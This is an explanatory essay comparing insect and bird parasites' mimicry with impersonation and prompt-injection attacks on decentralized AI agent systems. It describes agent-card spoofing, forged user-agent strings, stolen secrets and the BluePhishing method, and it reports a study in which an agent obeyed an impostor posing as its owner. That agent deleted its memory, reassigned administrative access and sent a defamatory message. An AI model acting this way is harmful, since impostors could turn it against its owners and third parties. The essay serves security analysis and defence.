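# Mimicry attacks on the coordination signals of decentralized AI agents, compared with brood and social parasites

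## How colonies, nesting birds and groups of AI agents coordinate

In a mimicry attack, an impostor copies the features that members of a group use to recognize and direct one another. Cuckoos do something similar when they lay eggs in other birds' nests, as do some ants, butterflies and beetles that live inside insect colonies at the colonies' expense. Groups of AI agents may also be vulnerable. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools and exchanging messages. In a decentralized system, separately run agents divide up work without a central controller. They coordinate through names, capability descriptions, messages, shared records and votes. An attacker who copies these well may receive the tasks, information and trust that the group reserves for its members.

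### Signals, cues and mimics

Biologists define a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response evolved too. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* takes this definition from the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips and contrasts signals with coercion, such as a push, which makes another animal move without needing an evolved response. Flower colour is usually a signal. In many plants, according to *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals*, it evolved through selection for being conspicuous to pollinators, and pollinators use it to find food.

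A cue is a feature that receivers use as information although it did not arise for that purpose. For example, mosquitoes use exhaled carbon dioxide to find people, but people do not exhale it to attract mosquitoes. The same feature can be a cue in one species and a signal in another. The spider *Myrmaplata plataleoides* has the body shape of a weaver ant, and predators avoid most ants because ants defend themselves well. The shape is a cue in the ant because predators had little influence on its evolution there, but it is a signal in the spider because they strongly influenced it. *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry* calls this "cue mimicry" and warns that cues and signals are hard to tell apart in the field because one trait often serves several functions.

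In software, signals are created by designers instead of evolution. The name field in a message is a signal because someone put it there for other agents to read. The time an agent normally takes to do a job is only a cue, but a monitoring program may well use it to spot intruders. For this reason, some attackers described in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) keep their running times, delegation choices and number of turns within the range of honest agents. The paper doesn't compare them to ant-shaped spiders, but the analogy shows that an impostor may have to copy more than the official credentials.

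Mimicry involves three parties: the mimic, the model it resembles, and the receiver it deceives. Bolas spiders, for example, give off a chemical that resembles the sex pheromone of female moths, and male moths fly towards it and die. The spider is the mimic, the female moth is the model, and the male moth is the receiver. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, describe this sort of deceptive communication as the exploitation of an existing signalling system. Here, the spider exploits the male moths' existing attraction to the pheromone.

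### Brood parasites and social parasites

A brood parasite leaves its young for another animal to raise. The common cuckoo, for example, leaves its egg with a pair of smaller birds, which incubate it and feed the chick. Nearly 60 of the 144 species in the cuckoo family are obligate brood parasites, which depend entirely on hosts to reproduce, according to *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China*. Other birds lay in others' nests only occasionally, sometimes choosing nests of their own species.

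Social parasites live off the labour of a social insect colony. A female cuckoo bumblebee comes out of hibernation after other bumblebees have founded their nests. She enters a nest, kills or subdues the queen and lays eggs that the host's workers rear. Her species has no workers and collects no pollen. *Born in an Alien Nest* points out that thick armour and strong jaws help a parasite fight her way in, but the host workers must then adopt her and care for her offspring. Signals matter most in getting the workers to do this.

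*The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* follows the strict definition of "social parasite", which covers only parasites that are social species themselves. Biologists also use the term more loosely for butterflies, beetles and other solitary animals that live off a colony. Not every social parasite depends on deceit. Boot, Sozanski and colleagues (2026), in *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling*, studied an ant whose whole colony lives for long periods inside another species' nest. They argue that selection can favour honest signals from a parasite when both sides benefit from not fighting.

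### An ant colony without a controller

No ant directs the colony, not even the queen. *The Ecology of Collective Behavior* (Gordon, 2014) describes how colonies regulate their foraging, nest maintenance and reproduction through simple cues, most of them chemical. Each worker responds to the cues she encounters. She recognises nestmates by the colony's shared odour, which is carried by waxy compounds on their bodies called cuticular hydrocarbons. Some species also communicate through vibrations. A worker follows a pheromone trail to food, and if she finds any, she lays more pheromone on the way home, which attracts more workers. When the food runs out, the ants stop adding to the trail and it evaporates.

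Ants can also coordinate without trails. Harvester ants collect scattered seeds that a single ant can carry, so directions to a particular place would be of little use. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models how these colonies match the number of foragers to the food supply. Returning foragers touch antennae with ants waiting inside the nest. When food is plentiful, foragers return sooner, so the contacts are more frequent and more ants go out. This lets the colony adjust its foraging without any ant knowing how much food there is.

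This way of working takes little mental effort. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency* points out that colonies gain from communication that lowers the mental burden on each ant. A trail does so by storing the route on the ground, an example of what biologists call stigmergy, or coordination through traces in a shared environment. Quick acceptance of a familiar odour also saves effort, since a worker who inspected every arrival at length would hold up the traffic. *Recognition in a Social Symbiosis* distinguishes rejection errors, which turn away members, from acceptance errors, which let in outsiders. A guard who becomes stricter to keep out more outsiders will usually turn away more members too.

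The same quickness leaves a colony open to mimics. Cope and McBurney's model, which they built for simulated agents, puts the reason in one line of probability. A listener receives a signal *m* and wants to know a hidden fact *z*, such as where food lies. Some signals come from a reliable outside source (call this event *S*). The rest come from a speaker whose signals carry no information yet, and the listener cannot tell the two apart. What it can infer from the signal is a weighted average:

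P(z | m) = P(z | m, S) × P(S) + P(z) × P(not S)

As long as some signals are genuine and informative, the listener does better by acting on *m* than by ignoring it. Any speaker that copies *m* can then trigger the same reaction. Cope and McBurney studied agents with shared goals, where such copying helps both sides establish communication. A parasite can copy *m* for its own benefit, and a false signal may then leave the listener worse off than silence would. In that case, the listener benefits from reacting only while genuine signals are common or valuable enough to outweigh the harm from false ones.

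Insect nests are worth invading because they offer parasites food, brood, a stable climate, protection by defenders, and workers that rear young. Many parasites of social insects exploit the workers' habit of passing food from mouth to mouth. Most of them, according to *Hit‐and‐run trophallaxis of small hive beetles*, rely almost exclusively on chemical mimicry to avoid attack. Some also make sounds that raise their standing in the colony. The parasites then touch a worker in a way that makes it give up food.

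### How AI agents divide their work

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent acts. Asked for a holiday plan, a chatbot returns text, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and explains that agents need one another because a hotel's agent and a railway's agent belong to different companies, and the traveller's agent has to find and deal with both. In April 2025 Google proposed a common protocol for such exchanges, Agent2Agent (A2A), which does not require a central orchestrator.

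Laws and colleagues classify decentralized systems by how they divide a task and assign the parts. In one pattern, agents use a shared memory called a blackboard. An agent posts a task to the blackboard, any qualified agent may claim it, and the result goes back to the blackboard. Agents need not address each other, but the blackboard is a central component that an attacker can target.

In negotiation, agents decide together who does what. The classic scheme is the 1980 Contract Net Protocol. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its five steps: an agent announces a task; others bid with estimates of their confidence, cost and time; the announcer awards the task to the best bidder; the winner carries it out; and the winner reports back. Other systems replace bidding with debate, or give all the agents the same subtask and combine their answers by consensus. Laws and colleagues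 regard negotiation as resistant to malicious agents because no single participant controls how the task is split up. However, it requires many rounds of messages, which take time and money.

In hop-by-hop delegation, the user's task goes first to the agent whose advertised abilities best match what the task needs. That agent does the part it can handle, then sends a successor the original task, all the work completed so far and a description of what remains. A language model chooses the successor using the advertised abilities of neighbouring agents and a few stored records of similar past tasks. This continues until an agent judges the work complete and returns the answer to the user. The method is efficient and leaves each operator in control of its own agent, but no agent sees the whole plan, and each trusts what the previous one wrote.

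All three patterns depend on signals, and five kinds recur. The table's last column gives each kind's nearest counterpart in an animal group. These are analogies, and some are loose.

| Signal between agents | What it changes in the receiver | Nearest animal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identity claim, often in an agent card that states name, skills and address | Whether to admit the sender and give it work | Colony odour; the look of an egg in a nest |
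| Task message | What the receiver does next | Alarm odour; a chick's begging call |
| Shared record | What the receiver takes to be known or finished | Pheromone trail |
| Vote | Which answer or plan the group adopts | The quorum by which some ants choose a nest site |
| Reputation | How much weight the sender's work carries | Little of the kind: colony odour marks membership, not past conduct |

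Many of these signals take almost no effort to produce. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) criticizes existing protocols, including A2A, for not distinguishing the capabilities an agent claims for itself from those someone else has attested. Reputation is harder to fake because it takes work to build, but it can become outdated. Some hop-by-hop systems use results from practice tasks with known answers to set each agent's capability scores. These scores then stay fixed, so an agent that later turns hostile keeps its scores.

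A trail pheromone prompts an ant to do one thing, whereas agents mostly communicate in ordinary language. A sender can therefore ask for anything the receiver is able to do. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) considers this free-form communication essential for agents to handle new kinds of tasks, but also counts it among the sources of new threats.

### Prompt injection

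Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The text may be in a web page, an e-mail, a tool's output or another agent's message. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses "prompt injection" for text that typically comes from outside the system and "prompt infection" for attacks that arise within it, for instance by passing from agent to agent.

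The weakness arises because a language model receives its entire input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains the operator's rules, the user's request and the web page that the agent has just fetched. Special markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing enforces this learned tendency. A programmer can send a database the command and the user's data separately, so that the database will not run the data as a command whatever they contain, but a language model has no such second channel.

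Injected text often succeeds by passing for an instruction from someone entitled to give one, which is close to mimicry. The agent it takes over, however, may not resemble a mimic. Laws and colleagues allow for malicious agents that were hostile when they joined and others that were honest until an attacker took them over, for example by prompt injection. The first kind resembles a cuckoo's egg. The second kind has a genuine name and history, so an identity check has no forgery to detect. It is more like an ant infected by the fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, which alters the ant's behaviour so that it climbs a plant and dies where the fungus can release its spores.

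### Borrowing from biology in computer security

Mazurczyk and Rzeszutko (2014), in *Security*, compared that fungus to the software that enrols a victim's computer in a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Their table lists ten such pairs. It matches an anglerfish's lure with phishing websites, and the kudzu vine, which smothers other plants, with attacks that flood a service until nobody can use it. One defensive example is a caterpillar that responds to the vibrations of an approaching predator but ignores rain and wind, much as an intrusion detection system should. The table includes no cuckoos or social parasites, but the paper reaches a closely related conclusion, that most of the cases work because an attacker exploits a victim's built-in reaction to certain signals.

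It is unclear how much security engineering owes to biology. In 2014 Mazurczyk and Rzeszutko called the resemblances largely a coincidence and found it uncertain whether vaccination had inspired signature-based virus scanners. But *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (Mazurczyk, Drobniak and Moore, 2015) counted antivirus software among the successes of biological inspiration. It proposed a general framework in which programs are organisms, networks are their habitat and information takes the place of energy. It also gave sensible reasons for caution. Biologists do not yet understand many natural mechanisms well enough to copy them. Many individuals die as species evolve, whereas the operator of a power grid cannot accept the loss of any critical system. Natural mechanisms also serve survival and reproduction, while computers have many other purposes.

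Artificial immune systems are the most developed attempt to copy a biological defence directly. The body makes a huge variety of receptors at random and removes those that would attack its own tissue. Similarly, the negative selection algorithm generates random detectors, discards any that match normal activity, and raises an alarm when one of the rest finds a match. Researchers have applied such systems mainly to detecting anomalies and misbehaviour. Mazurczyk and colleagues criticize the first generation for relying on very simple models of immunity and performing nowhere near as well as the human immune system. They call the later designs more rigorous and closer to the natural system, but this doesn't show how many attacks those designs stop. Their criticism deserves more weight than their praise because they want the approach to succeed. Detectors trained on past normal activity will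 also flag honest behaviour that is new, which is a problem for agents with open-ended tasks because they do new things all the time.

More recent work borrows general attitudes from biology rather than algorithms. *The Cyber Immune System* (Tallam, 2025) argues that parasites and attackers both expose weaknesses and force their victims to adapt, and it compares authorized test attacks to vaccination. The paper is an essay illustrated with a website breach, and it tests no defence. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human society as its model for securing AI agents. It lists counterfeit agents that pose as trusted colleagues among the dangers, and its worst case is a counterfeit that impersonates the agent responsible for approving drastic actions.

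Very little published work compares social parasites with AI agents. The closest example, *Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022), reviewed the tricks of ant-colony parasites and then simulated a colony in which a few members laid misleading food trails. Aswale and colleagues knew of no earlier study of misleading pheromone in an artificial swarm. Their simulated ants followed a few fixed rules and did not use a language model. Biologists have measured mimicry in nests and colonies, and security researchers have measured impersonation in software, but hardly anyone has tested whether findings from one field hold in the other.

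## Passing as a member: copied colony odour and copied agent identity

When an ant returns to her nest, most of the workers she passes touch her once with their antennae and walk on. A parasite can live among them if they treat it the same way. An attacker who sets up a false AI agent wants it to be accepted in a similar way, though the entry checks are quite different.

### How an ant recognizes a nestmate

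The cuticular hydrocarbons that carry the colony odour also keep an ant from drying out. They probably evolved for that purpose, so the odour began as a cue. Species differ in which compounds they carry, while colonies of one species typically carry the same compounds in different proportions (Lorenzi, 2021, *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*). Nestmates groom each other and pass food from mouth to mouth, which spreads the compounds until the whole colony smells much alike. This shared odour shifts with diet, nest material and season.

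Each worker remembers her colony's odour, a memory biologists call her template. She learns it from the nestmates around her and has to keep updating it because the odour shifts. When she meets another insect, she touches it with her antennae, which detect very small amounts of hydrocarbon, and compares its odour with the template. A foreign compound will usually provoke her, but so may familiar compounds in slightly wrong proportions. She moves on if the match is good, but if it is poor she may chase the stranger, snap at it, seize it in her jaws or try to sting it.

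Carpenter ants attacked nestmates that carried a single foreign compound, according to earlier work cited in *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues, 2011). But at least one ant species seems to judge by only a few compounds in the blend, so a mimic of that species would not need to copy the rest. The total quantity matters too. Residents react aggressively only above a certain concentration, and colonies tolerate newly emerged adults from elsewhere, whose bodies still carry few hydrocarbons.

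### Making, taking or lacking the odour

Caterpillars of the butterfly genus *Phengaris* produce some of the same hydrocarbons as their host ants, which carry the caterpillars into the nest. The caterpillars seem to copy the odour of ant brood, which is simpler than that of adult workers. Biologists assume that brood odour varies little from colony to colony, so the same inherited mixture can work in any nest of the host species. Von Beeren and colleagues cite a study of *Phengaris alcon* in which ants adopted caterpillars faster the more closely the caterpillars' odour matched the host's.

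A parasite can chemically resemble its host without having made the compounds itself. Torres, Tonione and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic and chemical divergence among host races of a socially parasitic ant*, analysed the hydrocarbons of the kidnapper ant *Polyergus mexicanus* and its hosts from 19 colonies. Kidnapper ants steal pupae from other ants' nests, and the stolen ants grow up to do all the colony's work. The kidnappers' hydrocarbons partly matched those of whichever of three host species they lived with, and the kidnappers also differed genetically according to host. They may have inherited a matching blend or picked it up from the workers around them, and researchers cannot tell which by comparing odours.

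Von Beeren and colleagues tested whether the silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* picks up hydrocarbons from a Southeast Asian army ant. The silverfish steals food in the ants' nests and often rubs itself against the workers. The researchers coated 60 newly hatched ants with a hydrocarbon labelled with heavy hydrogen and kept them for three days with 100 untreated workers, 21 silverfish and, as a control, 10 isopods (relatives of woodlice), which the ants ignore. By the end, the silverfish carried about as much of the label as the young ants, with medians of 45 and 46 nanograms per square millimetre of body surface. The untreated workers carried 11 and the isopods almost none.

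In a second experiment, researchers kept silverfish away from the ants for six or nine days. Hydrocarbons on the silverfish fell from 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine, compared with 106 on workers. The researchers then put other silverfish, one at a time, into a nest of 200 workers for up to 50 encounters. The workers seized 4% of those that had stayed with the ants, 26% of those isolated for six days and 20% of those isolated for nine. Most seizures in the six-day group happened in a single colony, where the ants caught every isolated silverfish, so the exact percentages mean little, but aggression rose in every colony tested.

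Two controls make it unlikely that isolation itself caused the attacks. Ants that had spent nine days away from their colony met almost no hostility on their return. Silverfish that spent 24 hours with young ants after their isolation smelled more like their hosts again and suffered less aggression. A silverfish that takes its odour from the ants has the colony's current odour, whereas an inherited odour could hardly keep up with the colony's changes. But the acquired odour wears off, and to regain it the silverfish must get close to ants that are now more likely to attack.

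A young *Polyergus* queen enters the nest of another species, kills the resident queen and acquires her chemical cues, after which the workers accept the intruder and raise her offspring. Torres and colleagues credit this finding to Johnson, Vander Meer and Lavine. According to Lorenzi, queens of the European species *Polyergus rufescens* carry only traces of hydrocarbons before the invasion. Once established, they carry more, in a blend that matches the host's. Having so little odour seems to help them enter the nest, and the matching blend seems to let them stay.

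Some parasites never acquire much odour, so residents have hardly anything to reject. Biologists call this "chemical insignificance". Females of the parasitic paper wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* arrive at their host's nest with about 20% as much hydrocarbon as the host. Their blend changes to match the host's after the invasion, but the total stays low all summer.

Lorenzi looked for signs that this makes the wasps lose more water. In 89 hours of video from 45 parasitized nests, the parasites were less active than the host queens, spent more time at the nest and rested more on its shaded back. Dominant wasps normally rest on the front, so rank alone does not explain why the parasites chose the shade. But this evidence is indirect. Lorenzi did not alter any wasp's hydrocarbons, partly because the parasite is too rare to risk in experiments.

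It is unclear how faint an odour has to be to protect an intruder. The isolated silverfish had only about a tenth of a worker's concentration, yet the ants attacked them more. Silverfish and wasps differ in many ways, but a weak odour evidently does not protect every intruder.

### How one agent finds another

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent that needs help goes through four steps:

1. **Fetch.** It downloads another agent's card from a standard location on that agent's web domain, from a catalogue of agents, or from an address that its operator has supplied.
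2. **Read.** Besides the name, address and skills, the card gives the login method. The descriptions of the skills are ordinary prose.
3. **Choose.** The protocol leaves the choice to the agent seeking help. Often a language model compares the descriptions with the task.
4. **Delegate.** It sends the task to the address on the card. The other agent replies with an answer, or with a task number for following the work.

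An impostor can copy something at each of the first three steps. The name is free text, so two agents can use the same one. An attacker can claim a role that its agent cannot fill, or word a skill description so that the model selecting an agent is more likely to choose it. An attacker can also copy an honest agent's whole card and change only the address, so that tasks meant for the honest agent go to the impostor.

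An encrypted connection confirms which domain a remote agent's card came from, but not that the domain belongs to the company named on the card. The login method mainly protects the remote agent from unknown callers and does little to help a caller check the remote agent's identity. Operators can sign their cards, but the protocol does not require them to.

The comparison with ants is weak here because a worker compares each arrival with an odour she already knows, whereas an agent looking for help may never have dealt with the other agent. Unless its operator has stored something to check the other agent's card against, the agent can only judge whether the card's description suits the task. In this respect, a card is more like a flower's colour, which has to attract strangers, than a colony odour.

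The security benchmark *A2ASecBench* includes spoofing among the attacks it runs on demonstration systems built with Agent2Agent. Such tests can reveal weaknesses in the protocol, but not how often an impostor would succeed against a company that deals only with agents on an approved list.

### People posing as an agent's owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how people impersonated the owners of working agents. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had their own e-mail accounts, files and command-line access. The agents talked to people and to each other mainly on Discord, a chat service, and each had to tell its owner from everyone else. The impostors were people rather than other agents, and no agent cards were involved, but the agents still had to judge a claimed identity.

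In one test, a researcher who was not the owner kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's user number, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not the owner's. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or to what it had detected, and it accepted the name without checking the number. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its name and reassign administrative access.

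Ash had already made the right comparison once, but the information about who was suspect stayed in the old channel. An ant, by contrast, carries her template wherever she goes. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's standing instructions, so that every new conversation starts with it. They add that this becomes harder when an agent works across several services that have no common, checkable identifier.

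In a later test, a researcher posed as Chris by the same method and reported an invented emergency about a named person. Ash sent the defamatory message to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post.

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, seemed to do better. A researcher e-mailed them claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and said that a thief had taken over Andy's e-mail and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, and took its reassurance as proof. A thief in control of the account could have given the same answer. The agents also confirmed each other's judgement, but this added little because both relied on the same account.

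The false identities may not have mattered much in some cases, since agents in the study carried out most requests from people who were not their owners and did not pretend to be. Ash gave one such person a list of 124 e-mail records after he claimed to be in a hurry. The disguise seems to have mattered more for drastic requests, such as wiping the agent's memory, because Ash had turned the same person away in the first channel.

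The study was not designed to measure how often impersonation works. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The team also ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to the agents. The cases show that a display name can be enough to take over an agent, but they can't be used to estimate the risk in a carefully run system.

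### False names on the open web

Outside the laboratory, many impostors copy a simpler label than an agent card. A program visiting a website normally identifies itself with a short line of text called the user-agent string. Some sites admit well-known AI agents based on this string alone, even though any program can send it. TechIntelPro, restating a report by the security company DataDome, warns that attackers can get into such sites by sending a false ChatGPT or Perplexity string.

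Attackers already copy agent identities. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one operator who posed as 32 AI bots while hunting for exposed credentials. Ahmed (2026) reported Cequence's research at the end of October in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*. According to Ahmed, the false names included those of crawlers run by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude, and the operator was looking for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files.

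The November article *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) also uses figures from Cequence. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because the visitor was trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. This was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Because this compares one large attack with a limited sample, it does not mean that most agent traffic is false.

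These false names are the closest match to the caterpillars that make their own hydrocarbons. In both cases the mimic produces the copy itself, and the same copy works on many victims because the original varies little from place to place. Every website that admits a particular AI agent accepts the same string, just as every colony of the host species recognises its brood by roughly the same odour. The match is weaker in how hard the copy is to make. A caterpillar needs biochemistry that presumably took many generations to evolve, while an attacker only has to type a line of text.

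Cequence also found an honest agent disguised as an ordinary desktop browser. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telephone company's sites, where it signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but nearly all of this traffic switched within about 48 hours, as expected if a single operator were updating its machines. The speed of the switch was a cue that the operator had probably never thought to hide. The telephone company's systems classed the traffic as automated but not malicious and let it continue.

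Impostors are harder to pick out when honest agents don't identify themselves. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports data from Arkose Labs, a security company, in which 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions from July to September 2026 included no verified disclosure of identity. A website that turned away every agent without one would reject nearly all the honest agents along with the impostors. Cequence advises watching what a visitor does instead of trusting its name. Both companies sell protection against automated traffic, so they have an interest in the problem looking large. But the false agent at the marketplace supports the advice, because it only tried to sign in and always failed, which would be suspicious under any name.

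### Stolen credentials and new identities

A check for forgeries will not find a stolen credential, because the credential is real. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used an AI tool called ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets that applications use to log in. The attackers' agents then used these secrets to act inside the affected organizations as the applications the secrets belonged to.

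One such secret can give access to many agents. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, creates AI agents from a template called a blueprint. According to Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026), anyone who can add their own credential to a blueprint gains access to every agent identity based on it, including those in other organizations.

Stealing an agent's secret is close to what the silverfish does, since both intruders carry something that came from the host. A silverfish must keep rubbing against ants to maintain its odour, and a thief needs a new secret once the owner replaces the old one. But the odour wears off by itself, while a stolen secret may work for years if nobody notices the theft. A stricter comparison might expose silverfish, because even those living among the ants carried only about half as much hydrocarbon as workers, but it would not expose the thief, whose copy is perfect.

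In November 2026 the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a way to obtain new agent identities without stealing a password. Proofpoint reported the method in *BluePhishing* (2026), and Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026) describes it in detail in Russian. An outsider prepares a blueprint and sends someone at the target organization a link to Microsoft's genuine approval page. If that person approves, Entra lets the outsider's blueprint create agents inside the organization. Microsoft describes this ability as a normal part of how blueprints work.

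One approval can lead to up to 250 agent identities. An ordinary employee can pass on only their own access rights, but an administrator can approve access for the whole organization. New agents may inherit the blueprint's permissions, and in Proofpoint's tests Entra's display did not show the inherited user permissions. The organization can control the original approval but cannot separately withdraw the blueprint's power to create agents.

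Press accounts differ on whether criminals are already using BluePhishing. The headline *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) implies that they are, but eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers. This agrees with Antipov's account that nobody has found evidence of its use in real attacks. The word "spoof" is also misleading, because the approval page and the resulting identities are genuine. The victim's mistake is to trust the person who made the blueprint.

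The closest parallel among insect parasites is perhaps the *Polyergus* queen, who needs the workers to accept her only once and can then fill the nest with her own offspring. The match is loose, since she takes the dead queen's odour by force, while the person who approves a blueprint grants access voluntarily.

Agents created in this way have no past, and neither does any agent that an attacker registers under a new name. They are more like newly emerged insects than like the wasp that arrives almost without odour. Colonies tolerate newly emerged insects although they carry little odour, and an open group of agents must also accept some members without a record if it is to grow. The wasp's faint odour, like a new identity, gives the receiver little reason for rejection, but it hides where the wasp came from, while a new identity hides what its owner has done before, as when Ash met the false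 Chris in a new channel.

The disadvantages of being unknown also differ. The wasp probably risks drying out, but a new software identity may put its owner at almost no disadvantage, and an attacker who loses one can create another. A new identity puts its owner at a real disadvantage only if the group gives newcomers less work or less access until they have earned more.

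## Forged signals of rank, need and danger

A parasite that passes for a nestmate is treated like any other nestmate, but it often needs more care than that. A *Phengaris* caterpillar enters the ants' nest at 1 or 2% of its final weight, and in some species the workers then feed it for 11 to 23 months. To get that much help, parasites copy the signals that workers and parents use to decide whom to favour. Some copy signals of high rank, others copy signals of hunger, and a few make the host queen seem dangerous. Attackers can likewise send AI agents orders under a false authority, exaggerated claims and false warnings, but researchers have tested some of these attacks much more than others.

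### Caterpillars and beetles that sound like queens

*Phengaris* caterpillars smell like ant brood, which explains why ants carry them home but not why ants then treat them better than the real brood. In a crisis, workers rescue the caterpillars first. Science News' *Caterpillar noise tricks ants into service* reports that in a famine workers will kill their own brood and feed it to a caterpillar. *Caterpillars Make Noises Like Ants* recounts that the ant queen behaved towards the caterpillars of one species as if they were rival queens. Researchers could find no chemical explanation, so they investigated sound.

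Many ants make faint scratching noises by rubbing a spike on one part of the body against a ridged patch on another. Barbero, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Queen ants make distinctive sounds that are mimicked by a butterfly social parasite*, recorded these noises in the ant *Myrmica schencki* and found that queens sound different from workers. When they played the recordings to workers through miniature speakers, queen sounds made the workers stand guard over the speaker far more than worker sounds did. The guards stood hunched and motionless with their jaws slightly open. Sounds of the parasitic butterfly *Maculinea rebeli* (genus now called *Phengaris*) also drew guards, and its pupae's sounds were as effective as the queen's.

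The caterpillars and pupae copied the queen's sound only roughly. Computer analysis could distinguish their sounds from those of both queens and workers, and to a human ear they sound nothing like a queen. But they were closer to queens than to workers, which was apparently enough to fool the ants. The signal also seems to vary less than colony odour. Queens of three *Myrmica* species make sounds that cannot be told apart by measurement, so a rough copy of one would be a rough copy of all three.

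*Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* (Sala, Casacci and colleagues, 2014) compared two butterflies whose caterpillars live with the same ant. Workers feed *Maculinea alcon* caterpillars mouth to mouth, while *Maculinea teleius* caterpillars hide in remote chambers and come out to eat ant brood. The researchers put ten workers in a small box with two speakers under a thin layer of soil and counted friendly reactions, such as walking onto a speaker, tapping it with the antennae or guarding it. Over 81 trials with nine colonies, the insect sounds always drew more reactions than white noise. Workers responded about as much to the sounds of *M. alcon* caterpillars taken from nests as to those of queens. They responded much less to the sounds of *M. teleius* caterpillars from nests, although the two species' sounds were about equally similar to queens' when measured.

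Measured resemblance therefore predicts ants' reactions poorly. Sala and colleagues suggest that loudness may explain the difference, since the *M. alcon* caterpillars were 4 decibels louder than the queens and the *M. teleius* caterpillars 8 decibels quieter. However, they did not vary loudness separately from the rest of the sound.

Their result is a reason for caution about a study of rhythm published in 2026. De Gregorio, Sondej and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythmic signaling of ants and butterflies with varying degrees of myrmecophily*, analysed recordings of 56 insects from two ant species and nine butterfly species. ("Myrmecophily" means living in association with ants.) Each sound consists of a series of pulses. For every two successive intervals between pulses, lasting t₁ and t₂, the researchers calculated

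r = t₁ / (t₁ + t₂)

A steady beat gives an r of 0.5. If one interval is twice as long as the other, r is about 0.33 or 0.67, a pattern called double meter. Every group of insects produced a steady beat, but only the ants and the caterpillars most closely tied to them also produced double meter.

De Gregorio says in the University of Warwick press release *Bug beats* that by matching the ants' beat, caterpillars "can convince them they belong", but the study did not test this. The researchers did not play the rhythms to ants, and they leave the rhythms' function to later research. The match is also incomplete, because the most ant-dependent caterpillars paused longer between bursts than the ants did and kept a steadier beat. That group contained only eight caterpillars, three of them from a species that the researchers do not class as a parasite, so double meter may have more to do with living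 close to ants than with deceiving them.

Queens of the parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi*, which live in the nests of other *Myrmica* species, also sound more like their hosts' queens than like the workers, according to *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*. This is partly because their sound organs have a similar shape to those of the host queens. The parasite is itself a *Myrmica* queen, so the resemblance may come partly from kinship, which a beetle does not share with its hosts.

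The ants that live with the beetle *Paussus favieri* do not attack it, though it eats both their adults and their brood. In *The Pied Piper*, Di Giulio, Maurizi and colleagues (2015) recorded nine of these beetles and found that each made three kinds of pulse. One was most like the sounds of the host's queens, another was most like those of its workers, and the third was equally close to those of workers and soldiers. The researchers then played the sounds to pairs of workers, while an observer counted the reactions without knowing which sound was playing. Only the queen's sounds and the beetle's made workers stand guard, and the queen-like pulses did so about as often as the queen's own sounds. The beetle's other pulses made some workers dig at the speaker, as ants do to free trapped nestmates. *Paussus* beetles are rare and hard to rear, so nobody knows whether they choose their sounds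 to suit the situation.

In all these experiments, the workers were reacting to sounds played through a speaker. Workers guard a queen in the same way, and they often tap with their antennae before sharing food. But none of the researchers tested whether a silenced caterpillar or beetle got less care.

### Orders that claim authority

A group of AI agents has no queen, but its members give some instructions more weight than others. An operator's rules are supposed to outrank a user's request, and both should outrank text on a web page. An attacker can therefore try to make a request look as if it came from a higher-ranking source. In some systems, the attacker's agent can also appoint itself coordinator.

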